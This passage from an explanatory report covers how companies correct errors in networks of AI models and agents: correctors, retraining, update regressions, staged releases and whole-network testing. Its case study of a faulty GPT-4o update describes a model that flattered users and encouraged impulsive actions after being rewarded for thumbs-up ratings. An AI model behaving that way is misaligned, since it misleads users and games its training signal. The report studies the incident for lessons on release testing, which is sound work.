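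The correctors removed nearly all the false detections used to build them and kept nearly all the real pedestrians. Precision, the share of detections that are right, improved only slightly on the held-out detections, even though these came from the same video. The experiment is good evidence that a teacher can quickly pass on specific corrections, but weak evidence that it can pass on a general skill.

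Preparation took 23.5 seconds on a laptop, and calculating the correctors then took 1 millisecond, or 24 milliseconds for a version with two planes per cluster. Retraining the student would have taken several minutes, and retraining the teacher hours. The time saved was modest for a student this small.

Missed pedestrians are harder to correct than false detections, because the teacher has to check everything the student rejected. The 2017 version of the experiment used a larger teacher, which Tyukin and colleagues report needed 0.01 seconds per image patch. Each video frame contained 400,000 patches, so checking them all would take over an hour per frame and about 20 days for the 435-frame video. They therefore passed the teacher only patches that the student had almost accepted, so it never checked pedestrians that the student had rejected with high confidence.

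In the 2018 version, the teacher labelled 717 such near misses and judged that 307 showed pedestrians and 410 did not. The researchers then built a corrector from a single missed pedestrian and tried several thresholds:

| Threshold | Missed pedestrians recovered (of 307) | New false detections (of 410) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 137 | 169 |
| 0.10 | 87 | 86 |
| 0.15 | 45 | 35 |
| 0.20 | 10 | 14 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 2 |
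| 0.30 | 1 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.25, one example was enough to recover eight pedestrians, but it also produced two false detections. Lower thresholds recovered more pedestrians but added roughly one false detection for each.

### How a wrong correction spreads

A student also learns its teacher's mistakes. When Tyukin and colleagues added correctors for missed pedestrians in the 2017 experiment, false detections rose at some settings. They inspected the new false detections and traced all of them to the teacher, which had accepted objects that looked like people, figures of the wrong size, and some patches with no pedestrian at all. The 2018 version ignored the teacher's occasional errors and scored the student against the teacher's labels, so its results measure agreement with the teacher and probably make the method look slightly better than it is.

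As the student improves, the teacher's errors account for a larger share of their disagreements. Suppose that in 1,000 documents the student misreads 50 and the teacher misreads 5, with no overlap. They disagree on 55 documents, and on 5 of those the corrector would replace a right answer with a wrong one. Once the student misreads only 5, half of all disagreements come from the teacher's errors. If the same teacher serves all 40 offices, its errors affect all of them.

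A correction that works in one office can cause errors in another. In an office that handles German invoices, the company might add a rule that a full stop followed by three digits marks thousands. If it copies the rule to an office in London without specifying that it applies only to German invoices, an extractor there may read a parcel's weight of 1.250 kg as 1,250 kg.

Retraining can also change which features an internal signal responds to, so a corrector built for the old version may flag documents more or less at random. Search systems have a similar problem, because the lists of numbers they store to represent documents may not match those a new version produces. *RAGFlip* (2026), a study of what goes wrong when a company replaces its search component, cites earlier work that trained a new version to keep its numbers comparable with the old ones. Without such training, the company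 has to rebuild its correctors every time the model changes. It should also record which version each corrector belongs to, since old and new versions run side by side during a gradual release.

Rules written in plain language carry over to a new model more easily, but the new model may apply them differently. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) compared several versions of Anthropic's Claude on small programming tasks. One version wrapped its output in an extra layer of data, and another wrote JavaScript where the task called for Python. The test was small and manual, but a difference like this can break a handoff if the next program expects the old format. The survey *Learning-enabled collaborative intelligence in search and rescue robotics* describes the same problem in robots that misjudge a route because they interpret a shared map differently.

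### Communities with a manager and an auditor

*Augmented Artificial Intelligence*, by Gorban and colleagues, extends the teacher and student to a community of systems, called experts, in which any expert can teach any other. To choose between two classes, each expert produces two numbers. The larger number determines its answer, and the difference between the two measures its confidence.

The experts first learn from a shared collection of solved problems. The expert that answers a problem correctly with the most confidence becomes its "owner". Training pushes owners to be correct and confident, and the other experts to at least avoid large mistakes. The community then labels new cases without human help, using either the most confident expert's answer or a vote among the few most confident. An expert that disagrees with the label, or agrees with too little confidence, gets a corrector.

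This makes confidence very important. An extractor that confidently reads 1.250 as 1.25 would become the teacher for German invoices and pass its error on to experts that had read the figure correctly but with less confidence. The proposal therefore needs its "ultimate auditor", which could be a customer who complains about a bill.

The manager also assigns more experts than a task needs, for reliability, and adds some randomness to its choices so that less experienced experts get practice. If it always chose the current best expert, the others would never improve and the community would depend on one system.

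Correctors accumulate in this scheme, and Gorban and colleagues propose absorbing them by retraining. The expert with all its correctors is the teacher, and a copy without them is the student. The teacher labels real and randomly generated cases, and the student trains until it gives the same answers. The student then returns to the community without the correctors. The main purpose is to restore the regular, high-dimensional pattern of signals that new correctors need to work.

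The procedure does not require the original labelled data, because the teacher can label any input, but it works only if the student has enough capacity. *General stochastic separation theorems with optimal bounds* (2020), which repeats the proposal, notes that the student's skills change during this training, so the step has some of the risks of retraining that correctors were meant to avoid. It also makes a wrong correction harder to undo. The company can delete a bad corrector, but after absorption the mistake is in the weights, and the company has to restore an older copy or train again.

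The manager and the auditor are central, but the retraining is local because each expert absorbs its own correctors. It becomes central if the experts share one model, as the document company's agents do. The plan is a conceptual framework, and its theorems do not show that a community of such systems would improve over time.

### Retraining step by step

Central retraining starts with errors from the whole network. For the German invoices, the company would:

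1. Collect misread invoices from all 40 offices, with the original documents.
2. Write the correct answers and add variations, such as other amounts and layouts. The data should also include work that the model already does well, so that training preserves it.
3. Train a new version of the shared model.
4. Compare it with the old version on fresh German invoices and on a fixed set of other tasks. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends filling such a set with core tasks and past failures, and running it after every change to the model, its instructions or its documents.
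5. Release the new version to one office, then to several, then to all.
6. Keep the old version, so that every office can return to it.

A staged release limits the damage from a fault that the tests missed, but a small first stage can also miss rare ones. If the first office processes 1,000 documents without a fault, the true fault rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, there would be 120 faults a day across all 40,000 daily tasks.

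### What retraining can do that patches cannot

A corrector recognises known kinds of mistake, but retraining can remove their common cause. The extractor makes these mistakes because it reads all numbers as if they were English. Correctors would deal with German full stops first, then Swiss apostrophes, then each new format as somebody reported it. A model trained on numbers from many countries might learn that the format depends on where a document comes from, and could then read a Brazilian invoice correctly even if nobody had collected any. The reviewer runs on the same model, so after retraining it would also no longer make the extractor's mistake when it opened the original invoice.

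Some evidence suggests that retraining helps with unseen cases. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) trained six models on newer text and asked them about articles published after that text ended, so the answers could not have come from the articles. Five of the six improved, with an average gain of 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, found much larger gains in mathematics and logic when developers trained basic models to reason step by step. They attribute much of this to better instruction following, so the models may have become better at using what they had already learned.

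### Forgetting and update regressions

Retraining adjusts weights that the model also uses for other tasks, so it can damage skills that nobody meant to change. Researchers call this *forgetting*. An *update regression* is a single case that the old version handled correctly and the new version gets wrong. Average scores can hide many of these regressions. Suppose the extractor misreads 400 of 40,000 documents a day before an update and 200 afterwards. The update may have fixed 280 documents and broken 80. The error rate has halved, but 80 customers a day now get an error they would not have had before.

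Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 164 programming problems. Each old version solved between 43 and 125 problems, and its successor failed 10 to 17 of those, a regression rate of at least 8% for every pair of versions. One problem was to find the number of collisions when n cars drive each way along a road. Qwen2.5 correctly answered n², but the newer Qwen3 answered n(n − 1)/2.

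In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, models trained on newer text also forgot some answers they had known. Even the models that learned most got wrong 9–16% of the true-or-false questions they had previously answered correctly. Raising the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, increased both learning and forgetting. A middle rate gave the best balance, because small steps taught the models little and large ones made them forget too much.

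Some of these losses are luck. A model that guesses on a true-or-false question may guess right before the update and wrong after it, without having forgotten anything. Harmon and colleagues subtract an estimate of this effect. On a test with k possible answers, if the old version scores a and the new one scores b, the share of questions expected to change from right to wrong by chance is

(1 − a)/(k − 1) · (1 − b).

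Suppose a model scores 80% on 1,000 four-choice questions before an update and 82% afterwards, but gets 50 questions wrong that it previously got right. The formula attributes 12 of those 50 losses to chance, leaving 38. The figure of 12 may be too low, because the formula assumes that the questions one version guesses on are unrelated to those the other guesses on. If the old version also guessed on every question the new one guesses on, chance would produce about 45 of the 50 losses.

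With this correction, Harmon and colleagues found mostly low to moderate forgetting across nearly 30 combinations of model and training method, and usually less in larger models. Narrow training was more harmful, and models trained on a large set of programming examples forgot a lot and gained little elsewhere. Some of the apparent loss of knowledge was a change in format, since some models answered a multiple-choice question with a number instead of the letter next to it. The next program in a chain might fail to process such an answer, even though a person would understand it.

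How much a model loses also depends on the skill. *CapTrack* (2026) measured what models lost after further training on legal material. Llama models' ability to work in several languages declined by up to 29.4%, while Google's Gemma models were largely unaffected. A company that retrained its model on English contracts could therefore make it worse at handling German invoices.

All these rates come from models much smaller than the best current ones, so they are a poor guide to how many answers a frontier model would lose. They are better evidence that a model can lose correct answers even as its average score improves. Measuring these losses takes repeated tests, because a model's answer can change from one attempt to the next. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) cites a study in which asking each question only once missed 42% of the items that had reliably changed. The paper itself compares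 versions from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol by asking each model 900 questions, 50 times each.

Developers can reduce regressions by including old tasks in the new training data or by using the old model as a guide. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) takes the second approach for image classifiers learning new categories. Developers can also keep both versions and send risky cases to the old one. Sheng and Lu tested several warning signs for this purpose, such as low confidence and large differences between the versions' predictions, but none worked best for every task and update.

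Returning to the old version also causes regressions. In the example above, it would repair the 80 documents the update broke but break the 280 it had fixed. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found that, in models that judge search results, undoing a successful upgrade could cause far more regressions than the upgrade itself. The number of regressions also depended heavily on the instructions the models received, so a central update can weaken local repairs if an office has tuned its instructions to the old model.

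### Two faulty updates

OpenAI and Waymo have each published a dated account of an update that went wrong. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Waymo's recall report to NHTSA explains that cars that had stopped for a school bus set off again because the software wrongly classified them as being in the bus's way and moved them to clear the road.

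| | GPT-4o | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| **Scale** | A chatbot with 500 million weekly users | 3,067 cars |
| **Faulty version** | Released 24–25 April 2025 | Released 20 August 2025, in wide use by mid-September |
| **Discovery** | Clear by 27 April | First known incident on 22 September, cause found in October |
| **Temporary measure** | New standing instructions late on 27 April | None in the recall report |
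| **Main repair** | Return to the previous version, begun on 28 April and finished in about 24 hours | New software, installed from 5 to 17 November |

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gives the figure for users, though not all of those users will have used the faulty version. NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week in October 2025. At that rate, the fleet covered roughly 16 million miles in the eight weeks between the first known incident and the end of the repair.

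In both cases, the fault came from a combination of changes. Waymo's cars already had a feature for moving out of the way of buses, and it caused this problem only after the August release changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked useful when tested separately. One rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. People sometimes prefer agreement, and a training signal that applies to every conversation can spread a bad habit to all of them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

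Before its release, the combined model had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it had liked it. Some expert testers found its behaviour "slightly off", but no release test measured flattery, and OpenAI released the model. A slower release might not have helped much, because the early users' ratings were part of the misleading evidence. OpenAI has since said that it will add tests for flattery and will let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the test results and user ratings are good.

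OpenAI's change to the standing instructions was the quickest repair in either case. The company sent it out on the evening of the day the problem became clear, and it reduced much of the harm while OpenAI prepared to restore the old weights. A rule can be a central repair as well as a local one if one company controls the instructions for every copy. OpenAI could then restore the weights quickly because it had a recent version to return to. By October, Waymo would probably have lost two months of other improvements by returning to the software from before 20 August, so it wrote a new fix.

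Waymo has also limited where its cars drive while it works on a repair. After some drove into standing water, it tightened weather restrictions and updated its maps by 20 April 2026, while it was still developing the software remedy, according to a later NHTSA notice. In the school bus case, the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times, but Waymo refused, The Texas Tribune (2026) reports.

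### What happened after Waymo's repair

The staged release makes the early results hard to interpret. According to the recall report, Waymo only began installing the new software on 5 November, the day of its letter to the Austin district, so some of the five violations the district counted after the letter may have involved cars still running the old software.

That can't explain the violations in 2026. The immediate cause of the 12 January incident was the remote assistant's wrong answer, not the faulty judgement about being in the way, and the NTSB lists another incident on 14 January. The November update may have removed the cause Waymo had found while other causes kept producing the same violation. NHTSA is still investigating, so this is only one possible explanation.

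In December 2025, Waymo gathered more data by recording the district's buses, apparently to help its cars recognise their signals. It told The Independent that the recordings covered various light patterns and conditions, and that its performance had materially improved. According to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026), Waymo also says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car gets a citation only if somebody records and reports the violation.

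These two cases show that an update can give every copy a new fault at almost the same time, and that the repair may take from days to months. They are no guide to how often central updates fail, because companies rarely publish detailed accounts of successful ones.

### Federated learning

*Federated learning* combines local training with a shared model. Each office trains its own copy on its own documents and sends only the changed weights to a central server. The server averages them and returns the result to every office. If office i has nᵢ examples out of a total of N, and its training produces the weights wᵢ, the new shared weights are

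w = (n₁/N)w₁ + (n₂/N)w₂ + … + (n₄₀/N)w₄₀.

The company can use this method when customer documents must not leave an office, but the correction for a rare error gets little weight. If only one of 40 equally large offices receives German invoices, averaging reduces its correction to one-fortieth of its original strength. Repeated rounds can build the correction up, but the other offices' training may partly cancel it.

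Every office still receives the new weights, so the company needs the same regression tests as after central retraining. Finding the cause of a regression is harder, because the documents never reach the server. If one office mislabels its invoices, the central team can see that the office's weights changed but has to ask the office why.

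## Testing whether a repair helps the whole network

Adding a rule, attaching a corrector or retraining a model can make one component more accurate but the network's results worse. Suppose the document company's extractor leaves out the 20% sales tax on 900 of every 1,000 invoices. The company once noticed that it was requesting too little in its letters, so it set the calculator to add 20% to every amount. An invoice for €100 plus tax now reaches the calculator as €100 and correctly leaves it as €120. The other 100 invoices reach the calculator with the tax already included, so the company charges tax twice in those letters.

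Later, someone repairs the extractor so that it always includes the tax, and its accuracy rises from 10% to 100%. But the calculator still adds 20%, so €120 becomes €144 and every letter is wrong. The table gives the share of correct letters for each combination.

| | Calculator adds 20% | Calculator's rule removed |
|---|---|---|
| **Extractor not repaired** | 90% | 10% |
| **Extractor repaired** | 0% | 100% |

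A company that tested the two changes one at a time would reject both, although together they would correct every letter.

Anyone who reads the calculator's instructions can find this rule. A trained component can learn to compensate without a written rule, which is harder to notice. Sculley, Holt and other Google engineers (2015) warn in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that a model probably adapts to a steady error in its input. If someone then corrects the input without telling the model's owners, the model can suddenly start making mistakes.

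### Improvements that fail even after retraining

In the tax example, the company can solve the problem by also changing the calculator. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, studied cases where changing the downstream component is not enough. They call an upstream improvement *self-defeating* if the upstream model does better on its own test but at least one downstream model does worse, even after retraining on the upstream model's new output.

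Learning theory helps explain how this can happen. It divides a trained model's error into three parts:

- Some error is unavoidable because the inputs do not contain enough information.
- *Approximation error* is the extra error that remains because the chosen type of model cannot represent the best rule. For example, a model that draws only straight boundaries cannot follow a curved one.
- *Estimation error* is the further error that arises because training on limited or noisy examples does not find the best model of that type.

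An upstream improvement can increase any of the three. In one experiment, Wu and colleagues trained a neural network to sort photographed digits into two groups, with 0, 1, 4, 7 and 9 in one and the rest in the other. A second model used the network's internal signals to tell 1s from 7s. With more training images, the network got better at its own task, but the second model got worse. The network could treat 1s and 7s alike because they belonged to the same group, so its signals lost the difference that the second model needed.

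In another experiment, a change to the upstream network made its signals form tighter clusters for each digit. The downstream model could draw only straight boundaries and could not use the new arrangement as well as the old one, so its approximation error rose. A more flexible downstream model would probably have avoided the problem.

Information can also disappear when a repair fixes only one of two upstream errors that had cancelled out. Wu and colleagues trained one model to detect 7s and another to detect 1s, using images of 1s, 6s and 7s. A downstream model answered "1 or 7" if either model detected its digit, and "6" otherwise. Both upstream models had learned from labels that sometimes swapped 1 and 7. If both mistook an unclear 1 for a 7, the first model detected a 7, so the final answer was correctly "1 or 7". If only the first model is repaired, neither detects its digit and the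 final answer becomes "6". The downstream model then gets the same inputs as it would for a real 6, so retraining it cannot help.

The researchers found a similar effect in a system like one a self-driving car might use. One model estimates depth, the distance to each point in a scene, from a pair of camera images. Separate detectors use these estimates to find cars and pedestrians. The researchers replaced the depth model with one that had a lower average error and retrained the detectors. The detection scores below are average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects with fewer false detections.

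| | Old depth model | New depth model | True depths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average depth error | 0.820 m | 0.807 m | 0 m |
| Cars, Point-RCNN detector | 38.75 | 39.91 | 68.06 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet detector | 32.78 | 33.64 | 55.46 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN detector | 34.20 | 30.53 | 59.08 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet detector | 46.15 | 44.10 | 60.99 |

The new depth model was more accurate beyond 20 metres, where most cars were, but the pedestrian detectors only had to find people within 20 metres. Within 10 metres, where errors mattered a lot to these detectors, the model's average error rose from 0.237 to 0.270 metres. Perfect depth estimates would have improved every score by at least 14 points, so better depth information helps to find pedestrians. The paper gives no margins of error for these scores, so some of the two-point drop for Frustum PointNet could be due to chance.

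A second experiment swapped the roles of the two depth models and judged them by a measure that emphasises nearby objects. The replacement was now better at short range, but one pedestrian detector's score fell from 34.42 to 27.64, while the other's barely changed. The detectors were trained on pedestrians at all distances, although the test counted only nearby ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that noisier depth estimates for distant pedestrians made it harder for the detector to learn what a pedestrian looks like. If so, the estimation error rose even though the depth estimates for nearby pedestrians had improved.

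### Repairs to an image-captioning system

Wu and colleagues retrained the detectors after each change to the depth model. But companies often repair one component and leave the others unchanged. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, tested this kind of repair in a system that captions photographs. A visual detector lists words for what is in the picture. A language model turns the words into 500 possible captions without access to the picture, and a reranker picks the caption that fits the picture best.

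Building better components just to find out whether they help would have taken a lot of work, so the researchers paid people online to imitate them. In one task, workers corrected the detector's list of words, and the rest of the system then ran as usual. Other workers rated the final captions. The researchers did this for 1,000 photographs, with these results:

| Simulated repair | Satisfactory captions |
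|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Correct the objects in the detector's list | 69.1% |
| Correct the activities in the detector's list | 57.1% |
| Correct both objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Remove implausible or badly written captions from the language model | 59.3% |
| Pick the best of the reranker's top ten captions | 73.6% |
| All of these | 86.9% |

Correcting the activities did not help. The drop from 57.8% to 57.1% is only seven captions, which is weak evidence of overall harm. But the average rating for language also fell, from 4.51 to 4.43 out of 5. One reason was that the language model sometimes could not make a sensible sentence from the corrected words and produced phrases such as "a woman holding an office".

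Some corrections made individual captions clearly worse. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. After workers corrected the list, the language model gave a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses and produced a caption about a person instead. Most of the improvement from repairs was in captions that had been unsatisfactory, while some satisfactory ones got slightly worse.

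Improving the reranker helped more than improving the detector, which the system's designers had expected to help most. Even a perfect reranker could have produced satisfactory captions for only 80.8% of the pictures, because the others had no good caption among the top ten. Repairing all three components exceeded that limit by giving the reranker better captions to choose from. A company that looked only at the final component's mistakes would miss the benefit of repairing the earlier ones.

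The workers probably corrected errors better than any component the designers could have built, so these gains are closer to upper limits than to forecasts. But the full set of simulated repairs cost only $1,850 and showed which component to work on first. The document company could do the same by having staff correct the extractor's figures on a few hundred invoices and then running the rest of the chain.

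### Corrections built on corrections

Sculley and colleagues describe a *correction cascade*, which starts when a team has a model for one problem and needs to solve a slightly different one. The quick solution is to add a small second model that corrects the first model's output. Someone may later add a third model to correct the second. Each correction depends on the exact behaviour of the models beneath it, so later improvements become harder to test.

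Eventually the team may reach what Sculley and colleagues call an "improvement deadlock", where improving any single component makes the whole system worse. The tax example is a small deadlock, since changing either agent alone reduces the share of correct letters from 90% to 10% or 0%. Sculley and colleagues suggest training the original model to distinguish the cases itself, or accepting the extra work of creating a separate model. They write from experience at Google and do not measure how often deadlocks occur.

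Research on correctors partly addresses this problem. Gorban and colleagues require that a corrector preserve a system's existing skills and that new fixes leave earlier ones intact. These are good requirements for a single component. The repaired extractor in the tax example meets both, since it still correctly reads every invoice it read correctly before and undoes none of its earlier fixes. The letters still go wrong because the calculator had adapted to the extractor's mistakes, and the requirements do not cover such adaptation.

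They also don't guarantee that the company can safely remove a corrector later. Removing it restores the original extractor, but it restores the original network only if nothing else has changed. If the company has since adjusted the calculator to suit the corrected figures, removing the corrector will cause new errors.

The arrangement of the correctors also matters. A dispatcher keeps them separate. In a stack, the second corrector works on the output of the first, so changing the first can give the second corrector cases it has never handled.

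A company may not know which components depend on the one it is repairing. Sculley and colleagues use the term *undeclared consumers* for systems that use a model's output without the model's owners knowing. For example, a program in the accounts department might read the extractor's figures from a log and add the missing tax itself. Testing the four agents in the chain would not reveal that program. If access to the log were restricted, the accounts department would have to ask for it, and the company would know to include the program in its tests.

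### Replacing one agent with a stronger one

Language-model agents can adapt to unexpected input better than the components of a 2016 captioning system, but replacing one agent with a stronger one can still disrupt a team. In *TeamTR*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three agents of different sizes to solve problems together, then replaced the smallest, which had 1.5 billion parameters, with a newer one that had 8 billion. The team's score on a mathematics competition immediately fell by 18% and recovered only gradually with further training.

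The drop largely disappeared when the researchers first trained the new agent on 500 examples of the team's conversations, keeping its responses close to those of the agent it replaced. That team also finished with a much higher score. The new agent came from a different generation of models and had to learn how the team exchanged messages, so formatting problems may have caused some of the initial drop.

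The effect also depends on which agent the company replaces. Hwang, Choi and Lee (2026) tested teams on questions that require web research in *Evolve Together, Fall into Place*. A team scored 48.3 with a strong model only in the web-browsing role, which they had identified as the bottleneck, and at most 28.3 with a strong model in a different role instead. Using strong models in other roles in addition to web browsing raised the score only to about 52.

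A team also has to make use of its stronger member. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) reports that teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short even when the researchers told them who the expert was. It attributes this to compromise between the expert's view and the others', which became worse in larger teams. By contrast, when Hwang and colleagues let teams revise their own roles and instructions, the successful arrangements gave more authority to the most capable member. A company that upgrades one agent may therefore also need to change how the team makes decisions.

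Giving every agent the strongest model is not always best either. On a test of formal logic, *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found that eight agents using a mixture of models scored up to 14.28 percentage points higher than eight using the best single model. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) found better results after adding a weaker model to a strong, varied team, perhaps because the weaker model made different mistakes. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, so the finding is exploratory. The same paper found that variety helped when a judge picked the best answer but not when the agents took a majority vote.

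Other evidence is more favourable to stronger teammates. In *AgentFugue* (2026), agents running on different models shared their findings through a common hub, and every model did better than before, with the weaker ones gaining most. One model briefly stopped improving when another of similar ability joined, then caught up after a stronger one arrived. These studies used different tasks and ways of combining answers, so they don't support a general rule about replacing an agent, but they are good reason for a company to test the whole team even when the new agent is clearly better by itself.

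### A test procedure for repairs

Suppose the company has written a rule that tells the extractor how to read German numbers. It could test the rule in this order:

1. Replay recorded invoices through the old and new extractors, and list every figure that changes.
2. Rerun the chain on the German invoice that caused the complaint, many times with the rule and many times without it. Keep the model version, the other instructions and the tools the same.
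3. Run the chain on cases that the rule should not affect, such as English invoices and parcel weights.
4. Compare results for the whole network, including the share of correct letters, the number of cases sent to staff, and the time and cost per letter.
5. Release the rule to a few offices, some with German invoices and some without, and compare them with similar offices that do not have it.
6. Record who owns the rule and when the company will try to remove it.

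Replaying saves work because the company can run the extractor alone. But once a figure changes, the recorded messages from later agents are out of date, so those agents have to run again. The *TeamTR* experiments show how much this can matter in training. If researchers update the agents one after another but keep using conversations recorded at the start, the second agent learns from data that are out of date by one update, the third by two, and so on. With n agents and equal changes, these add up to

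0 + 1 + … + (n − 1) = n(n − 1)/2,

or 3 for three agents and 28 for eight. In a team of eight, accuracy on a mathematics test was 58.7% with old recordings and 87.9% when the researchers collected new conversations after every update and limited the size of each change. For a team of three larger agents, this method used only about 11% more tokens. These results concern training, but a test that relies on old messages has the same weakness.

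The rerun in step 2 checks whether the company has found the decisive error. If the extractor's figure is now right but the letter is still wrong, the cause may be a second error or a downstream rule like the one for sales tax. When the company has several repairs to test, it should also try them in combination. Ten repairs make 1,024 combinations, so it would have to concentrate on combinations of repairs that affect the same figures.

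Cases that seem unaffected need testing because small changes can have unexpected effects, and no single warning sign reliably predicts which answers a model update will break. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes a business search product whose instructions passed every test with one version of GPT-4. With two newer models, 2% and 2.7% of the tests failed. *AI Assurance* (2026) points out that one question often passes through several model calls, such as a safety check, a search and a formatting step, each of which a company must retest. If five calls each failed independently on 2% of questions, almost 10% of questions would meet at least one failure.

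The comparison of whole-network results needs enough cases to distinguish a real effect from luck. Hwang and colleagues found that rerunning an unchanged team changed the outcome of about a third of the problems. If a share f of outcomes changes by chance, equally often in each direction, the difference in success rate between two runs of n tasks has a standard deviation of about

√(f/n).

With f = 1/3, the standard deviation is 13 percentage points for 20 tasks and 1.8 points for 1,000. A company would need about 530 tasks for a five-point drop to equal two standard deviations. It would need fewer tasks for a chain with more consistent results.

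In that study, an automatic test compared the old and new versions of a team on the same 20 problems. If the old version solved 10, the system rejected the new one only if it solved 8 or fewer. If the problems are independent, this rule would reject a harmless change about 25% of the time. About 40% of the time, it would also accept a change that lowered the true success rate from 50% to 40%. Hwang and colleagues chose a lenient threshold because a strict one would rarely have caught real harm with so few problems. The document company handles thousands of tasks a day, so it can run a much larger test.

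A release to a few offices can also disrupt central monitoring. If the repair involves a new model version, a monitor that learned the old version's normal behaviour may raise false alarms or, worse, miss real problems. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an agent whenever its model changes, and reinstating it only after the monitor has a new baseline and the agent has passed its checks again. This may be excessive for a small update, but the company should at least recalculate the baseline before it relies on the monitor to judge the release.

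The removal date stops temporary repairs from becoming permanent by neglect. Sculley and colleagues give the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm whose system lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because it still contained obsolete experimental code. The German rule will be unnecessary once a retrained extractor reads the invoices correctly without it. When the date arrives, the company should run the same tests without the rule, because another component may now depend on it.

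## Choosing between local and central correction

Tests can show that a repair works, but the company still has to decide where to make it, and the answer can differ for each part of the job. For example, the company might stop a wrong letter in one office, search a central log for similar ones, and then repair the cause in the model that all the offices share.

### Five questions about an error

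The company can work through these questions for any error it finds:

1. Can somebody undo the harm? If not, put a check immediately before the action that causes it, and keep the check after the repair.
2. How quickly is the harm growing? If waiting is expensive, make the fastest change that somebody can easily reverse, such as adding a rule, taking one agent offline or returning to an earlier version.
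3. Could somebody spot the error by looking at one component? If so, put the check there. If it shows up only when several components' records are side by side, look for it centrally.
4. Does the task succeed when the company corrects one component and reruns it? If so, repair that component. If not, look for a second error or change how the components work together.
5. Do other components have the same fault? If not, repair the one that does. If many do, compare the cost of patching them with the cost of retraining the shared model.

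The questions about harm come first because staff can usually answer them in minutes, while tracing a cause may take days.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), includes a case study of Dayos, a company that automates office tasks and sorted its IT help desk requests in a similar way. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether somebody could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. An agent now handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample afterwards. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem but an engineer has to approve the fix. Agents do not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. IMDA gives no error rates for the three groups, so the case study does not show whether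 sorting tasks this way prevents harm.

Harm becomes much harder to undo once it reaches another organisation. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) notes that a supplier may ship goods or hire subcontractors as soon as an agent places an order. The buyer then has to rely on the supplier's cooperation, a contract or the courts, all of which work at human speed. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) describes repetitive, well-defined and low-risk tasks as ones agents can automate, but a task is hard to call low-risk if nobody can undo its mistakes.

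Some errors have no single faulty component to repair. In an example from IMDA, a customer support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while a second agent, which protects revenue, blocks refunds above a certain amount. Both agents are following their instructions, so somebody with authority over both has to decide the refund policy.

It is easy to misjudge whether other components share a fault, because a fault can be widespread even when the errors it causes are not. If only one office receives German invoices, all the wrong letters will come from that office, even if the other 39 extractors would misread the same invoice. The company can check by replaying the invoice through a few of them. If they fail too, it can still start with a repair in one office, but it should expect the same complaint from the next office that gains a German supplier.

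### Privacy, connectivity and local differences

A central team can trace errors better if it has every agent's inputs, but these may contain customer data that it has no right to see. The team often doesn't need the inputs themselves. In a 2025 trial that Reid and colleagues describe, 13 banks working with the payments network Swift improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. Similarly, an office could report how many German invoices it misread and send the central team an invented invoice that causes the same mistake. If the offices can't share even that much, each has to find its own errors, and perhaps nobody will notice that the errors share a cause.

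Central oversight also depends on a working connection, so a component that can lose contact with its overseer needs its own rule for what to do next. IMDA recommends that organisations deny an agent's action by default when human supervisors cannot be reached. This rule works for a payment, which can usually wait, but a driverless car that loses its connection halfway across a junction needs a safe way to keep moving.

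Even a connected component can act on old instructions. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises a purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000. During a several-day negotiation, somebody notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the central system. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new one. The central correction could have prevented this only if the agent had checked its limit again just before buying.

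When offices work under different conditions, the company should first try to make one repair specific enough to work for all of them. For example, it can apply the German number rule only to German invoices. But if two offices must treat identical documents in opposite ways, for instance because their contracts differ, they need separate rules.

According to IMDA, Tencent's coding assistant, CodeBuddy, combines local settings with a common safeguard. Each project can set how much the agent may do without approval. But a person must approve any command that looks suspicious, even if the project has already allowed similar ones.

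### Who can change a component

Reid and colleagues divide networks of agents according to who has authority over them:

- One organisation runs every agent, so it can check, stop or change any of them.
- Several organisations' agents meet under agreed rules, for example in an online marketplace. Each organisation can change only its own agents, while the agreement and the marketplace's operator govern what passes between them.
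- Agents meet on the open internet with no common authority. Each organisation can protect itself by distrusting the agents it meets, but nobody can stop the whole network.

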